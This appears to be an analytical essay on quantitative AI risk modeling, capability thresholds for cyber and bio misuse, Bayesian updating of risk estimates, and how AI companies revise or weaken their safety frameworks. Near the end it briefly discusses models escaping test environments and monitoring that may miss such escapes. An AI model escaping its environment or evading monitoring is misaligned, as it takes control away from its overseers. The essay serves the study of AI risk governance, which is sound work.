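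The usual calculation multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm done by a success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has reached it. If those chances are 50%, 20% and 10% for a three-step attack, 1% of attempts succeed. The calculation represents a model's uplift as a change in one or more of these numbers.

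*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, divides risk modeling into six stages, from choosing scenarios to combining experts' estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) to espionage by leading states. They estimated the risk without AI mainly from past incidents. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts then estimated how each of these numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular hacking problems. The experts gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five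 different experts for the other eight scenarios.

With the best models of late 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. Murray and colleagues had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, which makes this result less striking. The two decreases are doubtful because they came partly from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original data supported. In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten.

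Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but the calculation shows where the two groups disagreed. The groups' estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Better data on those quantities would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than another test of hacking skill.

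### From tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that estimates like these should help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first states how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit, and those become the capability threshold.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a particular attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If a regulator will accept an additional 1 in 10,000 a year because of AI, a model must not more than double each group's chance. The capability threshold should then be set at the level of ability that experts think would double that chance.

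This method puts different dangers on the same scale, and choosing a limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that an uncomfortable estimate is acceptable. The method also shows whether reorganising a list has made it laxer. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each of about 30 in a million. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, so the total hardly changed. If an AI company split one category into three and gave each the old limit, it would triple the total risk it accepts without raising any individual limit.

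A company that can't change the risk threshold may be tempted to lower the risk estimate instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest asking outside assessors to estimate only one step each, which makes it harder for anyone to aim for a convenient total. They also think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not dictate them, because the estimates are too unreliable.

Companies have made little progress in this direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes their thresholds as still largely qualitative. Some thresholds no longer include the numbers they once had. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Google DeepMind deleted "2x" as an example of substantially faster AI progress. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled hackers' productivity on important tasks. OpenAI has since removed that measure,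 for reasons that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as unknown.

### One update, worked through

In the example of the ten groups, the developer thinks before any trial that its model is equally likely to triple an attacker's chance of success at one step or leave it unchanged. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so tripling one triples the overall chance if the others stay the same. The expected multiplier is (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 2, so the expected added risk equals the regulator's limit.

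The developer then runs a trial in which people with the model do about as well as people without it. Suppose this result is three times as likely if the model makes no difference as it is if the model triples success. Even odds between the two possibilities then become three to one in favour of no difference, and the expected multiplier falls to (0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 1) = 1.5.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the model triples success | Expected multiplier | Added risk per year |
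|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One trial that favours "no change" | 25% | 1.5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A second, independent trial with the same result | 10% | 1.2 | 1 in 50,000 |

Someone who was 90% sure of the danger at the start would still be 75% sure after the first trial. Her expected multiplier would be 2.5, above the limit. The two sides still disagree after the trial, but they can now work out how much more evidence they would need to agree.

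The "three times likelier" figure depends on the quality of the trial, because a small trial often misses a real effect. The laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms. Finding nothing in such a trial would lower a 50% belief in a doubling only to about 40%.

The calculation also can't add a missing pathway. Suppose laboratory robots let some groups skip the step that the trial tested, and this adds a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year that nobody has thought of. The developer's estimate would still fall from 1 in 10,000 to half that, well within the limit, even though the true risk would be more than three times the limit. The developer also gave zero probability at the start to the possibility that a model makes success ten times as likely, and evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

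The trial also becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose that a year later the developer has a new model, with a 40% chance that its improvements turn "no change" into a tripling. The chance of a tripling is then 25% + (75% × 40%) = 55%, and the expected multiplier is 2.1. The developer is over the limit again, even without a worrying result, because the reassuring trial tested an older model.

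### Updating many numbers at once

A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many linked quantities. It is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain, such as how convincing a model's phishing emails are, and each arrow shows that one thing affects the chance of another. When someone enters new evidence at one point, software recalculates the probabilities at the others. If an employee opens a malicious email, the software can also work backwards to estimate whether persuasive writing or a weak filter is the more likely explanation.

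Jackson and colleagues propose such networks for cyber risk but have so far published only an illustrative one for phishing. It does not estimate whether any model has crossed a threshold, and they acknowledge there is no standard way to convert a test score into a probability.

Their example does show why defences belong in a risk model. They cite a study in which 54% of people clicked on links in targeted emails from an automated system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter with that detection rate checked every message, fewer than 2% of the targeted emails would get through and get a click. SaferAI's nine models leave out new defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, so they probably overstate some of the increases in risk.

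Jackson and colleagues also want a network's structure reviewed, as well as its numbers. Experts would check it for missing factors, and analysts would test whether it could have predicted later incidents, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude, from earlier data. If the network gave an incident a near-zero probability, it may lack a pathway. This test only partly solves that problem, because it works only after something has gone wrong.

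### A threshold that can be tested

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that every company could share. The one for hacking uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model completed the whole attack with fixed supporting software and a fixed 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Testers would also have to set the number of attempts in advance, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty.

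In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, GPT-5.5 completed it twice, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it six times. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity, but Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. If the two companies had shared a rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered stronger safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that the rule doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, so it adds nothing. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, it would take three successes in ten attempts.

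They also estimate that offering a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, and the estimate leaves out the help that models give defenders. Sensibly, they don't use this figure to justify the threshold.

For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a number. For automated research, they propose a threshold of progress at five times the normal rate for three months, because it is demanding enough to fit the definitions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies could easily agree to that threshold, but a shared minimum chosen this way will trigger late.

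### Rules for changing a threshold

Better calculations won't stop a company from changing a threshold for convenience. Anthropic's three revisions in 2026 were too few to show a pattern, but Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, so the frameworks may not have become weaker overall.

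Where companies published explanations of these changes, they failed to identify 64% of the significant ones clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed. The share was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. AI models did much of the classification and no second person independently checked it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Companies could make it easier to tell whether they changed a threshold because of new evidence or because the change suited them. The most useful step is probably to state beforehand what evidence would lead them to raise, lower or retire a threshold. A company might promise to raise its biology threshold only after two large trials find that models at that level give no real help, and to lower it if someone uses a weaker model in an attack. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend fixing risk limits in advance, and Anterola and colleagues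 recommend the same for test conditions.

Companies already state in advance how they will respond when a model reaches a threshold, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", but they rarely say what would change the threshold itself. OpenAI's five listing criteria could serve this purpose in future, but they did not constrain its removal of persuasion because OpenAI published them at the same time. A company that decides in advance what would change a threshold may tie itself to a poor test. Anterola and colleagues mention an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 against a preset level of 2, a difference that could easily be noise.

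People are also likely to judge a definition more fairly before they know which model it will delay. A company could therefore change its wording only when no release depends on the change. This rule follows from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's concern about motivated reasoning, but they don't propose it, and no developer appears to have adopted it. The rule would be hard to follow because large developers nearly always have a model close to release, and waiting could prolong the use of a definition that everyone knows is wrong. As a compromise, a company could apply stricter wording immediately and looser wording only after the next release.

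If the company changes the wording, it can report its results under both versions. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons if the threshold was read literally. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risks it cared about, and it changed the wording the next month. Readers could at least see that models had arguably crossed the old threshold before Anthropic changed it.

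Zhu proposes a related legal duty for companies to list every significant change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly suggests publishing the reasons for each change. The European Code of Practice already requires companies to explain how and why a framework changed, but a general description can satisfy this requirement. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which it made in February 2026. That revision dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Zhu found that Anthropic's explanation of the revision didn't mention this.

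Listing changes takes very little work, but repeating an old test takes more, and few companies will want to announce that a model fails last year's standard. Both sets of results need the same baseline to avoid the risk creep that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns about.

Requiring outside approval for threshold changes would be a stronger check. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a regulator's approval could be required for risky decisions about a model, and they consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable. The same power could cover changes to thresholds. At present, developers generally don't need permission to change their thresholds, and those that have signed the European Code only have to send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

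Approval would take time and require a regulator with rare expertise, but governments could contribute intelligence that companies lack about attackers. Requiring approval only for changes that weaken a commitment would reduce the burden. Zhu's study suggests that such a rule could work. Separate runs of its classification mostly agreed on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, although all the runs used Claude models.

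Jackson and colleagues would use incidents to check a risk model, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend collecting data on near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed their safeguards after the break-ins of 2026. This work mostly takes staff time, but a company also risks rebuilding its whole threat model around the latest accident. It can reduce that risk by recording its estimates beforehand, so that reviewers can tell whether an incident was a surprise.

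The last rule is to set expiry dates. Murray and colleagues write that their risk models will need constant updating and, in some cases, replacing. For example, one ransomware group used to steal and encrypt its victims' data, but increasingly only steals it. The European Code requires yearly reviews and OpenAI promises them, but these are weaker than expiry dates because the old conclusion stands if the review is poor.

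If a threat category expired automatically, a company could drop it by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the category until someone makes a case for removing it, and to let the reassuring evidence expire instead. Repeating the laboratory trial every six months, as its organiser proposes, would cost nearly $4 million a year.

A company could reasonably retire a category if the estimated risk stayed far below the limit for several generations of models, even when experts tried to draw out the models' abilities. It could still run a simple test occasionally in case the estimate was wrong. The fact that competitors' models already offer the same dangerous help is a poor reason to retire a category. One company's safeguards may then achieve less, but the danger has grown, and governments may need to respond in other ways.

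### When revision removes the commitment

Suppose a company promises to act when a model doubles attackers' chance of success. When a model gets close, the company raises the threshold to a tripling, and later to a fivefold increase. Each change might have a plausible reason, but no model would ever cross the threshold. Small changes of wording can have the same effect. For example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments when it revised its framework in 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

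The best protection is probably to revise estimates often and risk limits rarely. A good trial should change a company's view of what its model can do, but it can't show how much risk people ought to accept. Once a company has stated a risk limit, raising a capability threshold when no estimate has changed means it has decided to accept more risk, so it has to show which estimate changed.

Anthropic's argument about its competitors, for example, concerned how much risk to accept, which no test of a model can settle. People outside the company will bear much of that risk, so they have a strong claim to a say in the decision.

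### Learning about a disaster that hasn't happened

These methods work best when failures are common enough to count. Companies suffer many cyberattacks, so researchers can compare a forecast with what happens. As Anterola and colleagues point out, researchers can't do this for sophisticated biological attacks, which are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill.

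A few years without an attack are very weak evidence that attacks are rare. If attacks happened once every two years on average, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none in three years. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 a year, we would need about 30,000 years without an attack.

Analysts already use Bayesian networks to study other rare disasters. Jackson and colleagues cite ship collisions and chemical plants, where a fault in one unit can spread to others. For AI, developers could get some of the numbers from near misses, by counting how often models escape from test environments or how many hours a filter wasn't running. If models escaped ten times a year and one escape in 1,000 led to a disaster, the risk would be about 1% a year.

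A company can count escapes and see whether new controls reduce them. The one-in-1,000 figure would still be a guess, and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The count also depends on the company's monitoring, so a year with no recorded escapes might only mean that nobody noticed them.
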